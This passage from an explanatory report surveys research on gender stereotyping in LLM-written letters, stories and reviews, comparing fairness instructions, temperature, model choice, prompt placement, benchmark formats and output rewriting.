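The instruction worked best on GPT-3.5's letters. The share of agentic sentences in letters about men was 53.1 percent with the instruction, compared with 57.9 percent on the full benchmark. For women it was 52.0 percent, compared with 53.3. The gap apparently narrowed mostly because the letters about men became less assertive. The women's letters would look no better to an employer, though they would compete against weaker letters about men.

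In Mistral's reviews, both shares were higher with the instruction, by about 11 points for men and 8 for women. The model seems to have responded to the words "language agency" by writing more agentically about everyone. This is a guess, but the phrase is technical, and a small model could easily interpret it as a request for agency.

All three models date from 2023 or 2024. Newer models follow instructions much more reliably, so a fairness instruction might work better on them, but it might also make them overshoot more often. Results from GPT-3.5 can't show which of these effects to expect in newer models.

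### How the wording matters on newer models

Few tests so far have looked at how fairness instructions affect recent models' open-ended text. The two most informative tests from 2026 compare several wordings, but they measure which characteristics models give to characters, not how agentic the descriptions are.

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as gender, religion or income, and the researchers recorded which other attributes the model added. They counted an association when a model paired two attributes significantly more often than expected, such as by repeatedly giving women administrative jobs. They then ran 3,555 prompts under three system prompts, one without a fairness instruction and two with different fairness instructions.

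| Instruction in the system prompt | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Write "with a focus on fairness and objectivity" | 379 | 94 |
| Be "unbiased" and do not "propagate or rely on stereotypes" | 327 | 81 |

The general appeal to fairness had no measurable effect. The explicit ban on stereotypes cut associations overall by 17 percent, far more than chance would produce. It cut the associations that human raters considered harmful by 14 percent, but there were so few of these that the drop was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

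Even with the ban, 245 of the 393 associations that appeared without an instruction remained. The other 148 disappeared, and 82 new ones appeared. Much of this turnover is noise, since the ineffective fairness prompt also removed 96 associations and added 82. The counts also don't reflect changes in strength, because an association that weakened but stayed above the threshold is still counted. They cover 19 kinds of attribute, so they don't show how much of the reduction concerned gender.

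Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, studied only gender. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, for scripts and other media about a person in one of 22 occupational or domestic roles, and recorded the main character's gender. They compared the results with a survey of 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually performs each role. With no instruction, the main characters were male more often than the survey answers suggested.

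Of the three instructions the researchers then tried, one called for "diverse and balanced representation across genders" and another told the model not to default to a male protagonist. Both raised the share of female characters above the survey baseline in every model except a Swahili one trained largely on conversations with pregnant women and new mothers. In GPT-5.1, the correlation between the characters' genders and the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the request for balance and to −0.09 with the instruction against male defaults. A negative value means that the model tended to put women in roles that people associate with men.

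Whether that is a failure depends on the baseline. If a model made half of the characters in every role women, its output would have no correlation with the survey, but it would satisfy someone who wanted parity. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that matching the survey would reproduce the habits of the people surveyed, including habits they may want to change. But a developer who asks for balance presumably doesn't want a skew in the other direction.

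The study also did not test a placeholder instruction, so some of the shift could come from lengthening the prompt. Prompt length is unlikely to explain all of it, because the shift was consistently towards women.

Other recent results are mixed. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) reports that asking for diverse user profiles did not significantly improve any bias measure. In *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that models give in India, a fairness instruction usually reduced demographic differences in salary estimates, but it increased them for GLM 5.1 in both English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026), which covers job and news recommendations, instructions to avoid bias generally did better than a plain prompt that only assigned the model a role, but Gemma's job recommendations were fairest for gender with the plain prompt.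 Salary estimates and recommendations are much more constrained than a letter, so these last two results are weak evidence of how a model would describe somebody.

### Stated evidence and gendered terms

A developer could instead tell the model to use only the evidence in the request. If a user asks for a reference letter and says only that Maria organised an office move, the model has to make up the rest, and her gender is one of the few things it can draw on. Telling the model to describe only what Maria did would leave less room for invention, although the letter might be very short.

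No direct test of this wording seems to exist. Hossain's neutral prompt included a version of it, but combined it with the fairness instruction. In Wan and Chang's study, letters that models wrote from detailed biographies had a gap of 0.023, about half the gap in letters written from a name, an age and an occupation, possibly because the models had less to fill in. But the two sets of letters also describe different people, and the biographies themselves may differ between men and women. Giving a model evidence is also different from telling it to rely on evidence it may not have.

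Kazemi and colleagues tested the closest wording, an instruction to "match the actual demographics" of people who perform the role in the country named. It avoided the overshoot but brought no reliable improvement. The correlation with the survey changed by between −0.19 and +0.01, depending on the model. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation, because the five general-purpose models agreed well with the survey when the researchers asked them directly who performs each role (an average correlation of 0.81). The models did not apply this knowledge when writing. The instruction also supplies evidence about a group, which would be the wrong kind of evidence for a reference letter, since judging Maria by what most women do is stereotyping.

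A ban on gendered terms is easier to check, because a program can search the text for "he" and "she". Models do add such terms without any cue. In *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote 640 short texts, some of which didn't indicate the main character's gender. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote the texts as journalism or humour. When the original gave no gender, the models often added "he" or "she", and followed stereotypes when they did. Gemini turned one social worker of unstated gender into a "nice lady". When the original used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

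An instruction to avoid gendered terms might prevent these additions, but Kotek and colleagues did not test one. Even if it worked perfectly, it would probably not change the agency gap. "Took charge of the move" and "was patient and supportive" contain no gendered terms, yet they differ in what the agency score measures. The pattern in Pauli and colleagues' persuasive messages likewise persisted after gendered words were removed. A developer who checked only for pronouns could therefore wrongly conclude that the stereotype was gone.

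General words such as "fair" cover every kind of stereotype, but a model can interpret them in different ways. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, avoided "fair" and "unbiased" for this reason. When they asked a model what such words meant, it gave several answers, including "demographically representative" and "religiously diverse". They chose "equal and balanced" instead, which specifies equal numbers. That works for the genders of 24 characters, but it gives no guidance on how to describe a woman in a letter.

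### Asking the model to reason or explain itself

Some developers hope that a model will notice a stereotype if it thinks before it answers. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning first, usually by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question lacked the information needed to answer it, so the right answer was always one such as "Cannot be determined". The other two options were a stereotyped answer and its reverse.

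Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the share of right answers rose in ten, fell in eight and stayed the same in two. The lean towards stereotyped answers fell in nine, rose in ten and stayed the same in one. On one set, Llama 3 8B went from 43 to 76 percent right. On another, QwQ, a reasoning model, gave as many right answers as before, but its lean towards stereotyped answers rose from 0.35 to 0.70. QwQ's lean increased on all four sets, so today's reasoning models may not avoid the problem.

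Pearman and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. The probes could usually predict whether a model would choose the stereotyped answer, its reverse or neither, with or without written reasoning. The researchers conclude that gender bias remains encoded inside the models. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the probes predicted the model's own choice, and any choice should leave traces in a model's activity. The mixed answers are better evidence that reasoning is an unreliable remedy.

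These results may not carry over to letters and stories. In the multiple-choice tests, reasoning helped when the model identified missing information and declined to choose. A model writing a reference for Maria can't do that because it has to say something about her.

Dimgba and colleagues tested open-ended writing by asking three models for 24 short stories about professionals in each of 25 occupational groups. They first used a plain prompt, then asked for an "equal and balanced" mix of genders and ethnicities. For a third version, they showed each model the gender and ethnic mix of its plain-prompt stories, asked it to explain the pattern, and put the explanation into a new prompt. One explanation, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was that Western media and literature had skewed its management stories. The table shows how many of the 25 groups had exactly 12 women and 12 men.

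| Model | Plain prompt | "Equal and balanced" | With the model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 11 | 8 |

The simple request increased the number of balanced groups in all three models, though only by one in GPT-4 Turbo. Adding the explanation made Claude's output more balanced still, but made the other two models' output less balanced than the simple request alone. GPT-4 Turbo overcorrected when given the explanation, with women outnumbering men in 17 groups and men outnumbering women in none.

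The third prompt also asked for balance between the genders *within each ethnicity*, so Claude's gain may come partly from the more precise request. A better result also doesn't show that the explanation was true. Dimgba and colleagues treat the explanations as text that can be useful in a prompt, but don't claim that the models have insight into their own workings.

Asking for 24 stories at once also makes balance much easier. If a model picked each character's gender by tossing a coin, about 16 percent of the groups of 24 would be exactly even. With the plain prompt, 32 to 44 percent were, which suggests that the models were already alternating between women and men as they went down the list. A model that writes one story for each user can't do this, because it has no access to the other stories.

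The study also gives one example of how descriptions changed. In Claude's plain stories, common words for Asian and Pacific Islander characters included "patient" and "explained". With the explanation in the prompt, they included "optimized" and "led". The second pair conveys more agency, but the researchers do not report a comparable result for women and men.

### Prompts that look like a bias test

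A fairness instruction may also work better in a test than in ordinary use. Gao and Kreiss's study of physical attributes showed that mentioning gender can change a model's pronouns. The study varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it read like a test question. One plain version began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", followed by an attribute such as long hair. The version that mentioned gender replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun".

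They measured how far the shares of "he", "she" and "they" moved between two versions by adding up the three absolute changes and halving the total:

shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

If the pronoun shares go from 70, 20 and 10 percent to 30, 20 and 50 percent, the shift is ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4), or 0.4. The score ranges from 0, when the shares don't change, to 1, when the two sets of pronouns don't overlap. For most of the six models, mentioning gender caused an average shift of about 0.6. Making the prompt read like a test question usually had a smaller effect.

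The researchers also repeated two published bias tests, then reworded the prompts to make gender more prominent. The bias scores changed significantly, and some reversed direction. Gao and Kreiss prefer the explanation that training text about gender bias uses pronouns differently from other text, and a model given similar wording continues in the same style. The change does not mean that the models detected a test. Part of it may occur simply because asking for a "gendered pronoun" is a different question from asking for a word.

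If the words "gender" and "bias" in a fairness instruction cause the improvement by themselves, users will benefit too, because the instruction stays in the prompt after testing. But if the improvement also depends on the request looking like a test, it may shrink in ordinary use. LABE's requests look very much like a test, since few people would ask for a letter about "a 30 year old White female athlete". Most would give a name and use "she".

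Pronouns are also among the easiest things for a model to change. Gao and Kreiss warn against mistaking compliance with a prompt for real debiasing, and their results do not establish whether mentioning gender affects agency at all. A developer can test this by using the instruction with two sets of requests about the same people, one with explicit gender labels and one in the words of real users. If the agency gap falls only in the labelled set, results from that set overstate how much the instruction will help users.

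## Changing temperature, model and placement of the instruction

Without rewording a prompt, a developer can also change the temperature, the model, or where a piece of information goes. In tests so far, the choice of model makes the largest difference. Temperature usually has little effect, and when it has one, the direction varies. Nobody seems to have tested whether a fairness instruction works better in one place than another.

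### What temperature does to a probability

Before writing each token, a model gives every candidate a score, *z*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, after dividing each one by the temperature, *T*:

probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

The sum runs over all the candidates, so the probabilities add up to 1. With only two candidates, the formula raises their odds to the power 1/*T*. Suppose that at temperature 1 the next word has probability 0.8 of being "he" and 0.2 of being "she", so the odds are 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 4², or 16 to 1. At 1.5 they become 4^(2/3), or about 2.5 to 1.

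| Temperature | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Changing the temperature never makes "she" more likely than "he". A higher temperature brings their probabilities closer together, but it also makes other unlikely words more likely, including wrong ones, so the quality of the text drops well before the two pronouns are equally likely. A low temperature, which developers often choose for consistency, would remove almost all women from this model's stories.

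Changing how often "she" appears doesn't change which traits go with it. In an invented example, a model chooses only between "warm" and "driven", with "warm" more likely after "she is" and "driven" more likely after "he is". Both remain true at every temperature, so a higher setting might produce more women but describe them in much the same way. The gap between the descriptions, measured as the probability of "driven" after "he is" minus its probability after "she is", can grow or shrink, depending on the starting probabilities.

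| Probability of "driven" at temperature 1 | Gap at 0.5 | Gap at 1 | Gap at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 after "he is", 0.4 after "she is" | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 after "he is", 0.1 after "she is" | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

A low temperature exaggerates the difference between descriptions of men and women when the most likely word is different for each. If the most likely word is "warm" for both, a low temperature makes the model use it for nearly everyone, and the gap shrinks. A letter contains hundreds of these word choices, so the formula can't predict the overall effect, which has to be measured.

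### Tests at different temperatures

Six studies have varied the temperature, but most of them asked for very short answers.

| Task | What the model produces | Open-ended prose? |
|---|---|---|
| Animal stories | Up to three sentences of a story | Yes |
| People in urban places | "men" or "women" | No |
| Clinical cases | "male" or "female" | No |
| Nepali stereotypes | A score for agreement, or the rest of a sentence | Only the sentences |
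| Decisions about people | Computer code | No |
| Maths problems | A multiple-choice answer | No |

None of them compared how agentic descriptions were at different temperatures, so the effect of temperature on the agency gap is still unknown.

For the animal stories, Finkley and colleagues generated 1,400 stories per model at each temperature, mostly at 0.75, 1 and 1.25. They report that the mix of pronouns changed little in any model, and show this in a chart without a statistical test. A simple choice between "he" and "she" that was 80 to 20 at temperature 1 would have gone from 86 percent "he" at 0.75 to 75 percent at 1.25, a change that should be visible with that many stories. But many of the models' choices were far more lopsided, and temperature has little effect on a choice that is nearly certain. GPT-5.1, for example, avoided gender in 99.3 percent of its stories about birds. The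 range of temperatures was also narrow, so the result is weak evidence about a setting of 0.2.

In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked six older models whether men or women were more likely to be found in each of 62 urban places, such as a kitchen or a garage. They compared the share of "men" answers at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. For five of the models, this share differed between temperatures by an average of 5 percentage points or less per place. For the sixth, a small DeepSeek model, the average difference was 23 points. This model gave the two answers almost equal probability, and a very low temperature turns a slight preference into the same answer every time. The researchers also had GPT-4 write 5,580 very short stories set in these places, and men took the active role more often than women. GPT-4 wrote all the stories at temperature 1, so the finding about temperature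 applies only to the one-word answers.

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning by Large Language Models*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical cases in which the patient's sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis. They left the sex out and made four models answer "male" or "female". Temperature alone had no detectable effect (p = .95). The paper also reports a significant interaction, meaning that temperature affected some models more than others. However, the test for it appears to compare all 12 combinations of model and temperature at once, so it also picks up the differences between models. Its chi-squared statistic is 364.8, compared with 363.6 for the models alone, which leaves almost nothing for temperature to explain.

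In another part of that study, the models listed five likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1, the overlap between GPT-4o mini's two lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50, where 1 means the same five diagnoses. Two lists for the same patient would also differ more at a higher temperature. Tsintsiper and colleagues did not report how much they differed, so the drop doesn't show that bias grew with temperature. Likewise, a tester who counts the differences between Daniel's reference letter and Maria's should also count the differences between two letters for Daniel.

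The one test in which bias rose steadily with temperature may have a similar problem. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) had seven models rate their agreement with pairs of statements about Nepali society, one stereotyped and one contradicting the stereotype. The share of pairs in which a model agreed more with the stereotype rose from 0.36 at temperature 0 to 0.43 at temperature 1. Random variation alone could produce this rise, because if the ratings were entirely random, the stereotyped statement would get the higher rating about half the time, apart from ties. Adding randomness therefore moves a share of 0.36 towards 0.5. The statements were in English, and the figures combine gender with race, caste and religion.

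Pandey and Chhetri also gave the models the first six words of a sentence and let them continue. The share of stereotyped continuations barely changed, from 0.745 at temperature 0 to 0.740 at temperature 1. This task is closer to ordinary writing, but the scoring is doubtful. The paper defines a continuation as stereotyped only if its similarity to the stereotyped sentence is above 0.7. If three quarters of the continuations passed that threshold, the average similarity would have to be above 0.5, yet the paper reports about 0.22.

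Temperature clearly affected gender bias in computer code, though not in a consistent direction. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) had four models write short functions that decide, for example, whether a person is suited to journalism. They ran each function on imaginary people who differed in one attribute and called the function biased if its decision changed. The table shows the share of functions whose decisions changed with gender.

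| Model | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.2% | 20.9% |
| Codechat-bison | 5.8% | 14.7% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 24.4% | 11.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.7% | 5.3% |

A low temperature reduced gender bias in two models and more than doubled it in the other two. Both results are consistent with the softmax formula, because a low temperature makes a model produce its most probable text more often, whether or not that text is biased. Rabbi and colleagues also tested intermediate temperatures, but some of those results are inconsistent. For Claude at 0.6, for example, the share of functions biased by employment status is higher than the share biased by at least one attribute.

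*DIF* (Yin and Huang, 2025) gave eight open models maths problems while telling them to adopt an identity, such as "Female American assistant", and measured how much their accuracy changed. Changing the temperature added a lot of noise to the scores but produced no clear pattern.

A developer who wants less stereotyping therefore has no general reason to prefer a high or low temperature. Test reports should still state the temperature, because a low one can make a weak preference look absolute.

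### Choosing a different model

In the same animal-story task, the share of masculine characters ranged from 11.5 percent for OLMo 3 to 65.2 percent for GPT-5.1. In the clinical cases, at temperature 0.5, GPT-4o mini assigned female sex in 70 percent of its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 36 percent. No temperature change in either study produced a difference nearly as large as these.

However, the models agreed much more about which patients were women. All four labelled every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient female and every cardiology and urology patient male. The 50 cases cover 44 specialties, so most of these results rest on only one or two cases each. Su and colleagues found a similar pattern with urban places. The correlation between any two of their models was above 0.6, and all six associated beauty salons with women and sports fields with men. Switching models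 may change the overall number of women more than where they appear.

A model that does well on one task can also do badly on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of feminine animals of the six models in the animal-story study, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the most stereotyped bedtime stories of the 15 models in that comparison. OLMo 3 had a low share of masculine animals mostly because it tends to avoid gender, which wouldn't help with a letter about a named woman.

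### Whether larger or newer models stereotype less

The largest study of model size points the other way. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, tested 24 models in English and 29 other European languages, using 71,000 sentences linked to 16 gender stereotypes. GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design*, an account of the work by its lead author, gives an example for the stereotype that women are neat: "I vacuumed the entire house," followed by either "he said" or "she said". The researchers calculated how likely the model considered each version and turned the comparison into a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a stronger preference for the masculine version. They then divided the average score for masculine stereotypes by the average for feminine ones:

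stereotype rate = average masculine score for masculine stereotypes / average masculine score for feminine stereotypes

A rate of 1 means no stereotyping. The division matters because the greater frequency of "he" in the training data may bias a model toward it in all sentences. For example, a model with scores of 0.66 and 0.60 is biased toward "he" in both kinds of sentence, and its rate of 1.1 reflects only the difference between the two kinds.

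The rate rose with model size in every family. The models most strongly associated women with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with leadership, strength, toughness and professionalism. Three of the 16 stereotypes, including that women are weak, were neutral or reversed in most languages. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from examples of good answers, did not reliably lower the rate, and some tuned models had a higher rate than the versions they were tuned from.

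Rowe and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that gender stereotypes are patterns in text, and larger models are better at learning patterns. In line with this, the models generally had higher rates in the languages that they officially support. But the study measures the probability a model assigns to a sentence that somebody else wrote, and such measures can poorly predict what a model writes, as the earlier comparison of short tests with long texts showed. The largest model had 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than today's leading models, so the trend may not continue at their scale.

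*SPAGBias* reports in its main text that model size had little impact, but in an appendix that larger models were consistently more biased than smaller ones from the same family. Its figures don't fit the claim of little impact. The share of "men" answers changed by an average of 32 percentage points per place between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2, and by 22 between two sizes of Llama 3. These averages don't show whether the share rose or fell, so they can't confirm that the larger models were more biased.

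In Yin and Huang's maths test, by contrast, the models that solved more problems were less affected by the identity they had to adopt. The results may be compatible, because a more capable model should be better both at ignoring an irrelevant identity while doing arithmetic and at reproducing what people usually write about women.

Upgrading to a newer model can make stereotyping worse. GPT-5.1 made more of its animals masculine than GPT-4o did. In persuasive messages, GPT-5 distinguished more between men and women than GPT-4.1 did, and GPT-4o mini had a wider gap in its descriptions than GPT-3.5. These are all OpenAI models, and each pair differs in training as well as age, so the results don't establish a trend, but they are a good reason to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

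### What developers' own tests measure

Developers describe their safety tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. When system cards have included a test of social bias, it has often been the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Each BBQ item has a short scene and a question with three possible answers, which in the gender items are a man, a woman and "unknown". Some scenes contain the answer, and for the rest only "unknown" is correct.

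The bias score runs from −100, when every answer contradicts the stereotype, to +100, when every answer follows it. In open scenes, "unknown" counts as zero. A model that answers "unknown" 98 percent of the time and follows the stereotype in the rest would score 2. That is a good result for answering questions, but a model writing a reference letter can't answer "unknown".

In the clinical study, the measured bias depended heavily on whether the model could decline to choose a sex. Of the four models, GPT-4o mini leaned most strongly towards female patients when it had to choose. When Tsintsiper and colleagues allowed it to abstain, it always did. A tester using the same model and cases could therefore conclude either that it was the most biased of the four or that it had no bias at all.

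In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) put 360 of BBQ's gender questions to three small models as multiple-choice questions, as statements to rate and as open questions. The format substantially changed the measured bias, and sometimes reversed the order of the results. In one scene, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" when the question of who is bad at maths was multiple-choice, and strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy was. When the question was open, it answered "The boy".

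Even BBQ's open questions can be answered in a few words, so a low bias score in a system card is weak evidence about letters, stories or career advice. A developer who wants to rely on such a score should also look for results from matched prompts with full-length answers, and for the system prompt and temperature used to produce them.

### System prompt or user prompt

A user may mention their gender in a request, or a developer may put it in the system prompt, for example from a profile or a memory of earlier conversations. Users usually can't see the system prompt, so they may not know that the model has this information.

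*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) compared telling a model about the user in the system prompt ("You are talking to…") with telling it in the user's message ("I am…"). The study used six commercial models and 50 descriptions of people, which included "woman", "man" and "non-binary" as well as religions, political views and health conditions. The model then had to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups.

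A classifier scored how negative each text was. For each group described, the researchers subtracted the least negative score across all users from the most negative, then averaged these ranges over the groups. A wide range means that the model describes the same group much more negatively for some users than for others. The table shows how much wider the range was when the information came from the system prompt.

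| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

In five of the six models, the range was wider when the system prompt described the user's views than when the user's own message did, and the difference was greater in each developer's larger model. For example, when the system prompt said the user was a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told them that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When the user's message gave the same information, the model described centrists neutrally.

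The placement may not be the cause, though, because the wording also differed. The system prompt included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", which was missing when the user gave the information. That is close to an instruction to adopt the user's supposed point of view. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, which could explain why their ranges widened more. To isolate placement, a tester would have to use the same words in both positions.

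The study also measures negativity rather than gender stereotyping. Its score would probably not detect the agency gap, just as the sentiment classifier in Wan and Chang's comparison could not distinguish agentic sentences from communal ones. The score also uses only the two most extreme users for each group, so strong reactions to political views could account for much of it.

Unrelated text near a request can also affect the output. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models chose "he" or "she" for a person in a sentence, such as a mechanic who has finished a repair. The researchers then added an earlier sentence with a pronoun for someone else, such as the mechanic's customer. The customer's gender is no evidence of the mechanic's, yet it became the best predictor of the model's choice, and the correlation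 with human stereotypes weakened or disappeared. The models had to choose one of two words, so the effect on a whole letter could be much smaller, but a developer who includes a sample letter about a woman in the system prompt has reason to check whether her pronouns affect letters about other people.

None of these results shows where a fairness instruction works best. A direct test would run the same matched prompts with no instruction, with the instruction in the system prompt, and with the same instruction at the end of the user's message. Half the requests should come from longer conversations, since models may follow a system prompt less closely as a conversation goes on. If the agency gap is the same in both positions, the system prompt is more convenient because users don't have to remember to add the instruction.

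## Rewriting the output or retraining the model

Changing a prompt takes almost no effort, so a method that takes more is worth using only if it works better. Developers can rewrite a text after the model has produced it, restrict the words the model may choose, train the model further, or alter its internal activity as it writes. Of these methods, rewriting has the best evidence for reducing the agency gap. In the one direct comparison with a fairness instruction, rewriting usually left a smaller gap, but it rarely removed most of the original gap.

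### Rewriting communal sentences

Wan and Chang call their method Mitigation via Selective Rewriting. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a text with no fairness instruction.
2. The agency classifier labels each sentence agentic or communal.
3. The model receives the text and the labels, and lists edits that would make the communal sentences more agentic.
4. The edits replace the original phrases, and the classifier scores the new text.

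The rewriting prompt includes an example about a lawyer called Jenny. The original describes her as "always warm and helpful to all her coworkers", and the edited version refers to her "great leadership in her team". Her warmth is not evidence that she leads anyone. The added claim is harmless in a benchmark about invented people, but it could be false in a real reference. A developer would need to restrict the edits to facts the user supplied.

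Edits can also be too small to make much difference. In a review of an accounting professor called Carmen, the model changed four of the nine sentences, but the number of agentic sentences rose only from four to five. One edit turned her "unique perspective" into a "unique and strategic perspective".

Wan and Chang tested rewriting on the same samples of 96 prompts that they used to test the fairness instruction. The table shows the approximate size, but not the direction, of the agency gaps, calculated from their variances.

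| Model and text | Plain | Fairness instruction | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.018 |
| GPT-3.5, reviews | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| GPT-3.5, letters | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| Mistral, biographies | 0.047 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Mistral, reviews | 0.002 | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| Mistral, letters | 0.044 | 0.067 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.030 |
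| Llama 3, reviews | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3, letters | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.009 |

With rewriting, the variance between genders fell in six of the nine cases and rose in three. In seven cases, it was lower with rewriting than with the fairness instruction. The average gap was 0.031 in the plain texts, 0.040 with the instruction and 0.026 after rewriting.

A six-to-three split is weak evidence, as it was for the fairness instruction, but this comparison is better matched. Rewriting starts from a finished text, so much of the chance variation between texts is the same before and after.

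### Why rewriting can fail to close the gap

Some simple algebra shows what the method can do. Let *c* be the share of sentences that are communal, and *r* the share of those that rewriting makes agentic. The communal share afterwards is *c*(1 − *r*). Because the classifier has only two labels, the agency gap equals the communal share for women minus the communal share for men. If *r* is the same for both genders:

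new agency gap = (1 − *r*) × old agency gap

Rewriting a third of the communal sentences therefore cuts the gap by a third, even if the model cannot detect stereotypes. Rewriting all of them would eliminate the gap, because every sentence would be agentic. But if *r* is higher for men than for women, the gap shrinks less and can even grow.

Wan and Chang use Mistral's reviews to explain why the variance sometimes rose. The agentic share increased for all eight combinations of race and gender, but unevenly, from 13 percentage points for Black women to 27 for Black men. They suggest that majority groups may benefit more, but their figures don't fit this explanation well, since White men and White women each gained 17 points while Hispanic women gained 24. Each combination had only about 12 prompts, so chance could explain much of the unevenness.

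The "original" figures in that comparison match the full benchmark, where the gap was 0.041, rather than the 96-prompt sample, where it was 0.002. Compared with the full benchmark, rewriting barely changed the gap, which was 0.040 afterwards. On those figures, rewriting made 34 percent of the communal sentences about men agentic, and 32 percent of those about women. If both rates had been 33 percent, the gap would have fallen to about 0.027, so the two-point difference cancelled nearly all of the benefit.

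The scoring also favours rewriting, because the same classifier selects the sentences to edit and evaluates the result. If it labels a borderline sentence communal, a trivial edit may flip the label to agentic. No label can flip the other way, because the method leaves agentic sentences alone. The agency score can therefore rise more than a reader would notice. Scoring the rewritten texts with a second classifier, or asking people to compare them with the originals, would show how much of the change is real.

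Another approach is to have one model criticise a text and another revise it. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) tested this on stories by models that handle both images and text. A judging model rated each story's fairness in four respects and gave advice, and the writing model revised the story over several rounds until it was balanced enough. Both this method and a fairness prompt reduced bias in the characters' profiles and in the framing of the story. They were less effective against bias in agency and roles, and in the expression of emotion.

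### Agentic wording as a target

Selective rewriting shifts every text towards agentic language. A tool that turned agentic sentences into communal ones, at the same rate for both genders, would narrow the gap by the same formula. Parity gives no reason to prefer either approach, so the developer has to judge which kind of description serves people better.

*Gender and letters of recommendation for academia* linked communal descriptions to worse hiring decisions. This favours agentic wording, because a candidate who needs a job this year can't wait for employers to change their minds. According to role congruity theory, agentic wording might backfire for women, but newer evidence makes that less of a worry. Eareckson and Heilman (2026), in *Is what’s unexpected undesirable?*, ran six studies of twenty behaviours that people associate with men or women. Participants expected men and women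 to behave differently but largely found the same behaviours desirable in both, including when the studies concerned successful working people. However, participants judged behaviour in general, not job candidates, and Eareckson and Heilman also cite experiments in which evaluators found agentic women less likable and less hirable than equally qualified men.

The opposing argument is that communion is not a defect. In earlier ratings that Eareckson and Heilman discuss, participants rated how desirable traits were in American society from 1 to 9. Friendliness scored 8.30 for women and 7.32 for men. Even for men, it scored higher than aggressiveness (6.98) or forcefulness (6.58). *MANdatory* (2024), a review of research on men and gender equality, links a communal orientation to better relationships and wellbeing, although society still tends to value communal roles less. The surveys in *Worth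 Less?* (2018) found that people who hold agentic values most strongly see care-oriented careers as contributing less to society. A tool that treats every caring sentence as a fault reproduces the lower value placed on care. It could also remove mentions of the qualities that a hospital looks for in a nurse.

Removing warmth may be particularly risky for women. *Self-Presentation Strategies, Fear of Success and Anticipation of Future Success* (2017) cites research in which evaluators preferred women who showed both agentic and communal qualities, but rewarded men who were only agentic. If that still holds, a purely agentic letter would help Daniel more than Maria.

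Agentic wording also helps a candidate partly by comparison with others, so making everybody's letter more agentic gives nobody an advantage. Maria gains only to the extent that the gap between her letter and Daniel's closes. It would be better to add what each person did. Maria's letter would mention the schedule and the budget if she managed them, and Daniel's would mention that he looked after his colleagues if he did. This would make the two letters more alike by changing both, without requiring anyone to decide that leadership is worth more than kindness.

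### Removing signs of gender from letters

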